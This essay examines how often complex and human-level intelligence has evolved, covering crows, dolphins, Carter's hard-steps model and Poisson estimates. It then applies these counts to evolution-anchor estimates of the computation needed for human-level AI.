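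There is little sign that humans have wiped out the most intelligent of our more distant relatives. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out during a wave of extinctions caused by humans, climate change or both. The survivors' brains were on average 53% larger for their body size. If humans pre-empt other intelligent species, it may be mostly by preventing them from evolving in the future.

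Pre-emption doesn't seem to occur with complex cognition. Apes, elephants, crows and parrots have coexisted for millions of years, so the first clever animal did not stop the others from evolving. Pre-emption also requires a species that can make things, so human-level dolphins would probably not have prevented humans from evolving, and we might have expected to notice them. Their absence is therefore slightly better evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve than the absence of a second species with cities.

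### Looking for human abilities in other animals

Barton and Barrett complain that researchers look for human abilities in other animals and call what they find convergence. Such a bias can distort how many origins we count and how typical they seem, though it is not strictly an observer selection effect, because better research could correct it.

Lineweaver's example is Jerison's chart of brain evolution, in which dolphins, humans and a few other successful groups have their own lines while thousands of less remarkable species share a single one. If every species had its own line, the vast majority would be flat, and the chart would show that rising lines are exceptions.

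Brain size may also be the wrong way to identify origins of intelligence. *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* uses whales to argue that a large brain can evolve for reasons other than a need for complex thought. That explanation of whale brains is disputed, but the general point holds, so a fossil with a large braincase should not count as another origin of intelligence unless its living relatives also behave intelligently.

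We can also miss cases of intelligence because we favor familiar abilities. *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020) attempts an account of natural intelligence that does not favor the kind that depends on neurons. Mills and colleagues mention microbes that exchange signals and coordinate their responses to a changing environment. Counting such microbes would make intelligence seem far more common, but they do nothing like planning or tool use, so they are not evidence about how easily complex cognition evolves.

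Choosing human-like abilities makes sense when the question is how hard those abilities are to evolve. Lineweaver's comparison with elephants illustrates why. Tapirs, aardvarks and proboscis monkeys also evolved long noses. They show that an animal with an ordinary nose can evolve a long one without extraordinary luck, though not that life in general tends towards long noses. Crows similarly show that complex cognition can evolve from an ordinary bird brain without extraordinary luck, even though we noticed crows because they reminded us of ourselves.

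### Comparing three hypotheses

A small calculation shows how much hidden luck could matter. Suppose that complex cognition might have evolved in one of three ways:

- **Easy throughout:** most planets with life produce a suitable early animal, and some of its descendants develop complex cognition.
- **Lucky ancestor:** almost no planets produce a suitable early animal, but the rest is easy on those that do.
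- **Hard after the ancestor:** most planets produce a suitable early animal, but its descendants almost never develop complex cognition.

In this invented example, someone gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, then learns that complex cognition has also evolved outside the human lineage. The chance of this on a planet with observers might be 80% if the rest is easy and 1% if it is hard.

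| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of complex cognition off the human line | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | 40% | 80% | 66% |
| Lucky ancestor | 20% | 80% | 33% |
| Hard after the ancestor | 40% | 1% | 1% |

For "easy throughout", for example, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.32 / 0.484, or about 66%.

The evidence almost eliminates the hypothesis that intelligence was hard to evolve after the common ancestor. But "easy throughout" is still twice as probable as "lucky ancestor", as it was before the evidence. If a lucky ancestor was necessary, nearly all planets lack one, but every planet with observers has one, and other intelligent animals are as likely there as they would be if every step were easy.

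More independent origins would not help to separate the first two hypotheses. With two independent cases, the chances in the table become 64%, 64% and 0.01%. The probability of "hard after the ancestor" falls from about 0.8% to 0.01%, while the other two stay at about 67% and 33%. Whether birds and mammals count as one case or two therefore makes little difference in this example, because one good case is enough to make the third hypothesis very unlikely. If the end-Cretaceous extinction was itself a rare stroke of luck, it would belong with the lucky ancestor, because all the successful lineages on land shared it.

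We would need evidence about how the ancestor's own features arose to separate the first two hypotheses. Confirming a second origin of neurons would help, as would finding animal-like life that evolved separately on another planet. Neither would show how hard it is to get from complex cognition to human-level generality.

### Which kinds of luck matter to an AI designer

Any estimate of how many civilizations exist has to account for every kind of luck, but AI designers can ignore most kinds. Computers already exist, so building AI doesn't depend on oxygen levels rising, on asteroids missing the Earth or, as Shulman notes, on multicellular life evolving. If birds and mammals needed rivals to become more intelligent, engineers can supply those too, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaStar partly by having versions of the program play against one another.

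Luck in the design of nervous systems could matter much more. Shulman and Bostrom think a serious hidden design problem is somewhat more plausible in early neurons than in geology. Computer models predict the behavior of individual neurons well, but they might omit some detail that a large brain needs. The lucky feature could also be an inherited way of growing or wiring a brain that happens to keep working as the brain gets bigger. If such a feature arose on only one planet in a billion, engineers could not learn how rare it was by studying animals, because every animal they could study would already have it.

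Engineers can look for that feature directly, however, by recording from animals' brains and dissecting them. They may also not need it. Large language models run on artificial neurons far simpler than real ones, yet they have kept improving as engineers made them larger. Very capable systems can evidently be built without biological neurons, although these models also needed human-written text.

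## Estimating how easily intelligence evolves from a count of origins

Counting origins can replace some of the invented probabilities used in the comparison of three hypotheses. If crows, parrots, dolphins and a few others evolved complex cognition separately, we can estimate how often to expect it on another planet like Earth, much as geologists use a short record of earthquakes to estimate how often a fault will slip. The method works much less well for human-level intelligence, because we count no origins outside the human lineage.

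### Turning a count into an estimate

Suppose that a planet already has early animals like the ancestor we share with octopuses, and that their descendants have about 500 million years to evolve. Let μ be the number of times we should expect complex cognition to evolve there, leaving out the line that leads to any observers. If the origins are independent of one another, they follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The chance of exactly k origins is then

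μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

If μ is 4, the chance of exactly two origins is about 15%. If μ is 0.01, it is about 1 in 20,000.

To estimate μ from the count, we need a prior, meaning probabilities for the possible values of μ before seeing the evidence. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to each tenfold range of values and so suits someone who doesn't know even the rough size of the number. The paper explains that a uniform prior, the obvious choice, is a bad one because its effect depends on how the quantity is expressed. Treating every waiting time up to some enormous limit as equally likely puts nearly all the probability on enormous waits, whereas treating every frequency as equally likely favors short waits.

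With this prior, the best estimate of μ after k origins is k, and the chance that another such planet has at least one origin is 1 − (1/2)^k.

| Origins counted | Animals that might make up the count | Expected origins (μ) | 95% range for μ | Chance of at least one on another such planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Birds, toothed whales | 2 | 0.2–5.6 | 75% |
| 4 | Crows, parrots, toothed whales, elephants | 4 | 1.1–8.8 | 94% |
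| 6 | The same four, New World monkeys, coleoids | 6 | 2.2–11.7 | 98% |

A prior that treats all values of μ as equally likely would raise the last column to 88%, 97% and 99%. Even two origins make very small values of μ implausible.

All these figures apply only to planets that already have a suitable early animal.

### How the threshold, the denominator and independence change the answer

The count depends on how much ability we require before calling an animal intelligent. Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, lists insects and other arthropods that learn from one another, recognize individuals or use tools, and notes that having one such ability poorly predicts having the others. We could therefore count dozens of origins with a low threshold and none with a high enough one. The level our own ancestors had reached before the last few million years is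 a better threshold than the level of the cleverest other animals, because we want to know how hard it was to get as far as those ancestors did. Some animal will always come second to us, whatever level it has reached.

The choice of denominator affects the estimate even more. Mayr counted phyla, and two successes in about 28 phyla is 7%. He also made a version of the argument that divided one intelligent species by the roughly 50 billion species that have ever lived. Neither figure is wrong, but both estimate the chance that a given lineage evolves intelligence, rather than the chance that at least one lineage on a planet does.

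Dividing the count by time gives a rate of 0.8 origins per 100 million years (four in 500 million), but all the origins on Mussini's list fall in roughly the last 100 million years, when the rate was four per 100 million. If the rate had been constant, the chance that all four would fall in the last fifth of the period is (1/5)^4, or 1 in 625, so the rate must have risen. This doesn't affect the estimate of μ for a history as long as Earth's, but it matters for planets with less time. At a constant rate, we would expect 2.4 origins on a planet that has had animals for 300 million years, but on Earth's actual timetable there would probably be none yet.

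Finally, the formula assumes that the origins are independent. If all six depended on one lucky event, they should count as one. The estimate of μ would then fall to 1, with a range from 0.03 to 3.7, and the chance for another planet would be 50%. A compromise is to group the animals by the brain design they inherited, which gives three origins: birds, mammals and coleoids. But if the lucky event was the evolution of the neocortex, the mammals should not count, because our own ancestors had a neocortex too. That leaves two origins, or only the birds if octopuses are not considered intelligent enough.

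### A count of zero for human-level intelligence

No lineage outside our own is known to have reached human-level generality. If the expected number of other origins is μ, the Poisson probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which is 5% when μ is 3. We can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence would arise more than three other times on average in 500 million years on a planet like Earth.

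A count of zero sets no matching lower limit on μ, because we would expect to see zero whether μ were 0.01 or 10^−1000. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. For example, μ above 0.1 would mean at least one other human-level species for every ten or so such planets. Given the same count, the probability of this is 29% with a log-uniform prior that stops at one in a thousand, 14% if the prior continues down to one in a million, and below 0.1% if it continues to one in 10^1000.

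Humans may now be preventing other species from reaching our level of intelligence, so the estimate needs a correction for pre-emption. The simplest correction is to count only the time before *Homo sapiens*, which removes about 300,000 years from 500 million and barely changes the estimate.

A more useful correction also leaves out the long period when no animal was close to human-level intelligence. Based on fossils and living relatives, parrots may have had complex cognition for 30 million years, dolphins and crows for about 15 million each, and elephants for about 8 million. None of them evolved human-level intelligence in that combined 68 million years. The upper limit on the rate is then 3 divided by 68 million years, or one success per lineage every 23 million years. At that rate, four such lineages alive at once would produce a new human-level species about every six million years,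 and there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in the combined 68 million years. The dates for crows and parrots may also be too early, which would raise the limit further.

Even if pre-emption guarantees that the first technological species finds no predecessors, its members can still learn something about how hard the last step was from how long it took. If the step is easy, some species should take it soon after it becomes possible.

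### What Mayr, Sagan and later writers disagree about

Mayr first argued that only one or two animal phyla had become intelligent. He then wrote that among the thousands of subdivisions of the chordates (vertebrates and their close relatives), only the primates had developed high intelligence, and only in one small branch. He excluded crows and dolphins because he was counting only intelligence near the human level.

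Sagan also replied that there might be many evolutionary routes to a creature that can build a radio telescope, so the total probability could be substantial even if each route is unlikely. This argument is stronger than his reply about microbes being our ancestors, and it holds in the Poisson model because the rates of separate routes add together. A thousand routes with an expected 0.001 successes each give μ = 1, or a 63% chance of at least one success. But nobody knows how many routes exist, and the zero count limits their combined rate however many there are.

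Lineweaver objects that it is odd for Sagan's category to include only one species on Earth but supposedly many aliens. The warning is fair but proves less than Lineweaver suggests, because every category has only one member at first. Insects were the only flying animals for about 100 million years before pterosaurs evolved, but it would have been wrong to conclude then that flight was peculiar to insects.

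The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris takes the opposite view to Mayr. In his 2003 book, subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, he argues that something like human intelligence was probable once evolution was under way. He bases this on many examples of convergence, including the saber teeth that evolved in both marsupial and placental mammals. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) helps his case by distinguishing how reliably evolution fills a niche from how many species the niche can hold. If there is room for only one technological species, we would find just one however reliably it evolves. The paper also cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who thinks the earlier merger of two simple cells that produced complex cells is very unlikely to happen again.

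In 2006, Geerat Vermeij compared the ages of 23 supposedly unique innovations with those of 55 that had evolved repeatedly, and found that the unique ones were significantly older. We would expect this if other lineages had also evolved the old innovations and then died out. According to Mills and colleagues, Vermeij also studied groups that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently. Between half and three-quarters of those with a fossil record had five or fewer species, so they could easily die out without leaving a trace.

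Vermeij's explanation works well for complex cells, which are more than a billion years old, but badly for human intelligence. Our species is very young, so evidence of a recent rival has had little time to disappear. A technological species that lived five million years ago would probably have left something for us to find. Pre-emption better explains why we are the only one.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher of biology Russell Powell takes a middle position. He thinks that brains and minds evolve repeatedly, for reasons that should apply on other planets, but that human cumulative culture depended on an unusual set of accidents. This fits the two counts, which are several independent origins of complex cognition and none of human-level intelligence besides our own. But the count of zero fits equally well with a fairly easy last step to human-level intelligence, so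 Powell's pessimism about cumulative culture needs other support.

### Lineweaver's test from isolated continents

Lineweaver proposes comparing continents as another way to look for repeated origins. He argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, we should find different creatures that had evolved it on separate continents, but we don't find any.

Landmasses that were isolated for long periods are good natural experiments. South America was an island for most of the 30 million years before it joined North America. Australia has been isolated for about 35 million years and Madagascar for more than 80 million. Together they had roughly 150 million years of separate evolution on land without producing a species with human-level intelligence. By the same calculation as before, the upper limit on the rate is one success per landmass every 50 million years, which would still be fast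 compared with the billion years or so that complex life may have left. These landmasses were also smaller than Africa and Eurasia, so they had fewer lineages that might succeed.

Capuchins in South America and cockatoos in Australia both have complex cognition, so it is found on at least two of these isolated continents. They are an imperfect test of whether it evolved independently on each, because the capuchins' ancestors were already monkeys when they arrived, and cockatoos may have inherited some of their intelligence from early parrots.

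### Carter's hard steps

Timing provides a second check that doesn't depend on counting other species. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about 5 billion years to appear around a star that would last about 10 billion. Evolution and the burning of hydrogen in stars are unrelated, so we wouldn't expect them to take about equally long. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, Carter argued, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. He favored the explanation that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. It would then never appear on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear fairly late in the star's life.

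The delay would come from one or more hard steps, which are changes whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Carter's first two candidates, quoted in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

Hard steps have a surprising property, which Shulman explains with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Imagine that burglars must pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, and that we hear only about those who succeed. If every lock normally takes days, the successful burglars were all very lucky, and a lock that usually takes a year will have taken them no longer on average than one that usually takes a week. Each success is about equally likely to come at any moment in the time available. With n locks, the successes behave like n points scattered at random along a line, which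 on average divide it into n + 1 equal parts. For a planet that stays habitable for a time T,

average time of step r = T × r / (n + 1)

The time left after the last step should therefore be about the same as the gaps between steps. Carter first thought that the Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later estimates from climate models were only about 1 billion years, because the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) took the total habitable time as 6 billion years and revised the number of hard steps to between four and eight. His best fit was five, or six if life began on Mars and then reached Earth. The six were the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans.

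Under this model, more than one recent hard step is unlikely. If there were six hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, the other five should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them also fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 5 × 6 / 4,500, or 0.7%. Even for the 65 million years or so since the first primates, it is only about 7%. Shulman therefore thinks there has probably been no more than one hard step since primates appeared. Language and abstract reasoning, for example, are unlikely to have each required a separate hard step after the chimpanzee split, though one such step remains possible.

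### Estimating the rates from the dates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's method. They fixed the number of steps at four (the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and used the dates to estimate how long each should be expected to take. To allow for observer selection, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four steps would finish before the Earth became uninhabitable. For a single step with rate λ that happens at time t on a planet habitable until time L, the corrected probability density is

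λ × e^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λL))

As λ gets smaller, this levels off at 1/L, so a step expected to take a trillion years fits the date just as well as one expected to take 10^100 years. The dates can be evidence against very fast rates, but they cannot distinguish hard steps from far harder ones, much as a count of zero sets no lower limit on the rate.

"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" concludes that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The size of the excess depends heavily on how long a wait the prior allows. The paper justifies very long waits by noting that if a change requires one particular combination of N chance events, each with two equally likely outcomes, its probability is 2^(−N). Language might have needed a set of mutations that were useless separately, and if there were forty of them,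 the odds would be about one in a trillion. But if each mutation helped a little, natural selection could have accumulated them one at a time, as it did with eyes. Linguists and biologists still disagree about which account is right for language.

The model counts everything between the origin of sex, at least 1.2 billion years ago, and modern humans as a single transition, which makes intelligence look slow to evolve. This is a weakness, because most of that time passed before any animals had complex cognition, and several lineages have since evolved it separately. According to the paper, multiple instances of a transition could overturn its conclusion. Mussini recommends dividing the transition into smaller steps and counting the repeated ones, which would leave only the last stretch, from complex cognition to human-level intelligence, as a candidate for a hard step.

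### Whether the Earth was simply not ready

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been "greatly delayed" if intelligence evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues reply that there are several geological reasons. Based on the highest settlements, they estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level, so an earlier species could have been intelligent but unable to smelt metal. Complex cells need far less oxygen, but even they probably couldn't have evolved in the first half of the Earth's history.

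They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. For instance, complex multicellular bodies evolved in at least four groups besides animals. Bacteria evolved the ability to use light for energy at least twice, with different pigments. Those two groups may have divided the opportunities so completely that no third could evolve.

Carter had considered oxygen in 2007 and was not persuaded. He argued that living things made the oxygen, so its rise may itself have resulted from a hard step. He also noted that a shorter past combined with a shorter future would just bring the number of hard steps back to one or two.

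We can check this with the figures from Mills and colleagues. If the window for human-like animals opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we arrived 29% of the way through it. The chance that n hard steps would all happen that early is 0.29^n, which is 29% for one step, 8% for two and 0.2% for five. The timing therefore fits at most one hard step since oxygen reached modern levels. Any other hard steps would have to be older, in the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells, and crows and octopuses provide no evidence about those.

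In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), the physicist Paul Davies calls the case "far from proven either way". Watson accepts that slow environmental change delayed evolution, and has built such delays into a version of Carter's model, but he still thinks there were hard steps. Telescopes should find many planets with oxygen-rich air if Mills and colleagues are right, but only signs of simpler life, like that on the early Earth, if Watson is right.

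### How quickly apes became human

Mussini argues that the last stretch of human evolution was too quick to be a hard step. The human line evolved from an ape-like ancestor to *Homo sapiens* in 5 to 10 million years, while the candidates for hard steps are hundreds of millions of years apart. Many of the conditions that supposedly drove the change also exist elsewhere. Wild capuchins carry stones on two legs and crack nuts with them, and monkeys that hammer stones accidentally produce flakes almost identical to some early human tools. Brains also became larger in parallel in human populations on different continents. Neanderthals, whose line separated from ours more than 430,000 years ago, made multi-part tools, used fire and wore ornaments.

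The speed of the change is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rare accident might take a billion years to happen and then transform a species in a few hundred thousand. We need to know how much time passed before the change began.

Mussini has a better argument about the wait. Intelligent, social, tool-using animals have existed for 100 million years at most and could exist for about another 1.2 billion, so humans appeared very early in the period when they could have. More conservatively, we can assume that animals capable of the last step appeared 40 million years ago and that complex life has a billion years left. If the step were hard, a planet where it happened would be equally likely to take it at any time in that period, and the chance of taking it in the first 40 million years would be 40/1,040, or about 4%. If the step were easy, with an average wait of 20 million years, the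 chance would be 86%. The early appearance of humans therefore favors an easy step by about 22 to 1.

The ratio falls to about 5 to 1 if complex life has only 200 million years left, or if "easy" means an average wait of 200 million years. But Mussini expects the number of clever lineages to keep growing, which would make a hard step more likely to come late, and so make our early arrival more surprising if the step was hard. On balance, the timing is moderately good evidence against a hard last step, and better evidence than the zero count provides for either side. It doesn't show that the step is nearly certain on any planet with animals as clever as crows, because an average wait of 200 million years would still count as easy here.

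### Why we live on land

Lineages that evolve in water may be less likely to become technological than those on land. Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, address this by asking why we are land animals. They estimate that about one world per hundred stars could have both continents and oceans, while each star may have around a hundred worlds with an ocean, mostly under ice. Ocean habitats would then outnumber land habitats by about 10,000 to 1.

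They model the first technological species as a Poisson event occurring at rate λ, so the chance that at least one appears in a habitat lasting time t is 1 − e^(−λt). They assume land habitats last 10 billion years and ocean habitats 1 billion. If λ is the same in both, a randomly chosen technological species has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of living on land.

We might be unusual in living on land. If not, technological species must evolve more slowly in oceans, ocean worlds must stay suitable for less time, or fewer of them must be suitable at all. If slower evolution were the only explanation, their formula and their rate for land imply that technology would have to evolve nearly 3,000 times more slowly in oceans than on land for us to have about an even chance of finding ourselves on land.

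Living in the ocean may slow the evolution of intelligence. Water is about 800 times as dense as air, so moving through it takes much more energy. Even in pure water, an animal can see only about 80 meters, which leaves less time to plan an attack or an escape. Some researchers think this is why planning evolved after vertebrates moved onto land. Dolphins aren't a good test of that idea because they inherited their brains from land mammals. Octopuses could be, but nobody has shown whether they plan.

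The calculation makes clever use of a fact that most people take for granted, but its inputs are uncertain. The number of oceans under ice is a guess, and we don't know whether any of them has life. The calculation also concerns technology rather than intelligence, so these oceans could have many intelligent animals that don't develop technology because they can't light fires.

### Why human intelligence evolved only once

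Biologists can often explain why an animal is clever. Dornhaus compares cactus bees, which visit one kind of flower and are born knowing how to handle it, with bumblebees, which visit many kinds and have to learn. Learning is worthwhile when an animal's surroundings change, but slowly enough that what it learns stays useful for a while. Those conditions are common, so Dornhaus expects good problem-solvers to be common on other planets with complex life.

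Human intelligence is harder to explain in this way, because it goes far beyond what survival seems to require. Dornhaus thinks the most plausible explanation is sexual selection, in which a trait, such as the peacock's tail, becomes exaggerated because it attracts mates. Such exaggeration is common, but the trait it affects is largely a matter of chance, so a species with an exaggerated brain might be very rare.

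Mills and colleagues doubt that there is anything so special to explain. They note that anthropologists have struggled to identify a single uniquely human trait that accounts for our technology. That makes a gradual path to human intelligence more believable, but it doesn't show how often lineages evolve that far.

If Dornhaus is right, the zero count is better evidence that sexual selection rarely favors human-level brains than that such brains are hard to evolve. How often a trait evolves depends on both how often natural or sexual selection favors it and how easily it evolves once favored. Peacocks' tails are rare, yet nobody thinks long feathers are difficult to evolve. Human-level brains could be rare for the same reason, which wouldn't hinder engineers trying to build one, since they don't depend on sexual selection.

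## What convergence implies for estimates of the computing power AGI needs

Some forecasters have estimated the computation needed for human-level AI from the total computation that nervous systems did during evolution. Such an estimate is called an *evolution anchor*. They reason that this much computation was enough for blind trial and error to produce human intelligence, so it should also be enough for engineers. The figure is usually meant as an upper limit, because engineers may know better ways to search.

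A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. The two best-known estimates are easy to confuse because one is a speed, in FLOPS, and the other is a total, in FLOP.

### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing candidates takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and testing an animal's intelligence means simulating its brain. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (about 10^5, more than most insects have), that would make 10^24 neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Humans barely affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7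 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

Fitting a billion years into one year means running these neurons a billion times faster than in life, so the required speed is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron = 10^34 × FLOPS per neuron

The cost per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run |
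|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating neurons in groups | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 FLOPS |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOPS |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOPS |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2–12 billion | 10^43–10^44 FLOPS |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom is about a thousand times too low. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one operation every 17 minutes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice.

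The correction strengthens one of their conclusions. They wrote that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap between the fastest computer of the time, at 10^16 FLOPS, and the speed required. They quote a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, which would bring computers to about 10^31 FLOPS in a century, almost exactly the bottom of their published range. With the bottom corrected to 10^34 FLOPS, computers would still be a thousand times too slow.

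A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range corresponds to a total of 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

### Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total directly. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in Cotra's account could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra reasoned that the typical animal in our ancestry was tiny and used nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic worms, as the model. With 10^21 animals alive at a time, each performing about 10^4 FLOPS, over the 10^16 seconds or so since the first neurons, the total is

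10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS = 10^41 FLOP

This is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 FLOPS per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would perform about 30 times as many operations per second as Cotra's worms.

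Cotra gave a probability of only 10% to the evolution anchor, the hypothesis behind the 10^41 FLOP estimate, and another 10% to the possibility that even more computation would be necessary. The anchor was one of six hypotheses about what it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Three others, which extrapolated from the training of existing neural networks, had median estimates between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP and together received 65%.

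The hypothesis requiring the least computation was the lifetime anchor, based on the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOPS for a billion seconds (about 32 years), this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the estimate about a thousandfold because AI models learned less efficiently than children, and assigned the hypothesis a probability of only 5%. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17 because the evolution anchor includes the computation needed to evolve a brain, while the lifetime anchor starts with one that has already evolved.

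### Counting the planets that failed

Both estimates cover only Earth, where we know intelligence evolved. Suppose that only one in a thousand planets with early animals goes on to produce intelligence. An engineer rerunning evolution would then need about a thousand attempts, raising the expected computation from 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, it could be as high as 10^1041 FLOP. Because of observer selection, an estimate based on Earth's history would still be only 10^41 FLOP.

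Convergence makes such a large correction unlikely for the stretch from early animals to crows and dolphins. If complex cognition evolves μ times on an average planet with suitable early animals, a rerun succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−μ), so the average number of reruns needed is

1 / (1 − e^(−μ))

If μ is 4, the expected number of reruns is 1.02. We don't know μ exactly, and very small values would require many reruns. Averaging over this uncertainty with the log-uniform prior used for counting origins gives about 1.6 reruns if we count two independent origins and 1.1 if we count four. Either way, simulating the planets where intelligence fails to evolve less than doubles the computing power needed.

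The result is much less secure if all the origins depended on one lucky event. The count is then one, and the median number of reruns is only two, but the average is infinite because the prior leaves too much probability on extremely small values of μ.

Luck before the common ancestor adds to this total only if the unlucky planets had nervous systems, because a planet without neurons does no neural computation. But if only one planet in a billion with nervous systems evolves a kind of neuron that can support a large brain, rerunning evolution from the first neurons would take about 10^50 FLOP, unless engineers could copy that kind of neuron from living animals.

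### Sharing the cost among several origins

Earth's 10^41 FLOP produced several intelligent lineages. If complex cognition evolved separately in crows, parrots, toothed whales and elephants, evolution used an average of 2.5 × 10^40 FLOP per origin. The average would be 5 × 10^40 with only two independent origins and about 1.7 × 10^40 with six. More generally, it is 10^41 / μ, where μ is the expected number of origins per Earth-like planet. When μ is far below 1, dividing by it is roughly the same as multiplying by the number of planets where intelligence fails to evolve for each one where it does.

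Even six independent origins of intelligence reduce the estimate of the computing power AGI needs by less than a factor of ten, while the choice of neuron model changes it by a factor of ten billion.

An engineer also couldn't get the first clever animal with a quarter of the computation by stopping a rerun early, because the origins on Earth all came late. If animals did a steady 10^25 FLOPS for 600 million years, stopping the rerun at the point corresponding to 40 million years ago would reduce the computation by only 7%. Simulating fewer animals might save more. If the number of origins is proportional to the number of animals, simulating a quarter as many would reduce μ, the expected number of origins, from 4 to 1, and the chance of at least one origin would be 63%. A 95% chance would require a μ of 3, and so three-quarters of the animals, which would save only about a quarter of the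 computation.

### The stretch from crows to humans

These calculations stop at the level of crows and dolphins. Reaching human-level generality might take little more computation or vastly more. Suppose a rerun of evolution has already produced animals like these and continues at 10^25 FLOPS until one lineage reaches human level.

| Average wait for human-level intelligence | Extra computation |
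|---|---|
| 20 million years | 6 × 10^39 FLOP |
| 200 million years | 6 × 10^40 FLOP |
| 10 billion years | 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| 1 trillion years | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |

The first two waits would add about 6% and 60% to Cotra's total. The early arrival of humans favors waits of this length over much longer ones, but only by a factor of between 5 and 22, and it doesn't limit how long the wait would be if the last step is hard. If a crow's kind of brain can't be extended to human level, some of the computation that produced clever animals also wouldn't help reach that level.

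However, once a simulation had produced apelike animals, engineers would not have to keep simulating simpler ones such as worms. Ten million apelike animals, each with a brain running at a human's 10^15 FLOPS, would need 10^22 FLOPS, a thousandth of the planet's total. Simulating a trillion years of their evolution would take about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, assuming that they could still become more intelligent without the rest of the living world.

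By the same estimate, the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees account for at most 2 × 10^36 FLOP, about one part in 50,000 of the total. But the change could still have been a rare accident, even though it was fast and took little computation on Earth.

### Evolution was not trying to produce intelligence

Natural selection favors intelligence only when it helps an animal leave more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain also has drawbacks, such as using more energy, that can outweigh its benefits. Much of natural selection also concerned other things, such as the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal before, which an engineer would quickly learn to avoid.

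Cotra adds that population sizes depend on the food supply, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal may die in a flood that a stupid one survives.

This suggests that engineers could manage with much less than 10^41 FLOP, but nobody knows how much less. Shulman and Bostrom write that the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That would lower Cotra's figure to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP, and a single modern AI chip can perform 10^16 operations within seconds. The anchor is almost no guide to what an efficient search would require when the range is this wide.

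Crows, dolphins and octopuses all became more intelligent in environments that nobody designed to produce intelligence, so an evolutionary search for intelligence apparently doesn't need a very special environment. That is encouraging for engineers, though they can't estimate from it how many operations a better environment would save.

### Simulating the world as well as the brains

Evolution took place in a physical world that an engineer would have to simulate, which could greatly increase the computation needed for small animals. A nematode in Cotra's estimate performs only 10,000 FLOPS. If simulating its surroundings took a billion FLOPS, that would be 100,000 times as much computation as the nematode itself requires, and the total would rise to 10^46 FLOP. For an animal with a human-sized brain, simulating the same surroundings would add only a millionth to the computation.

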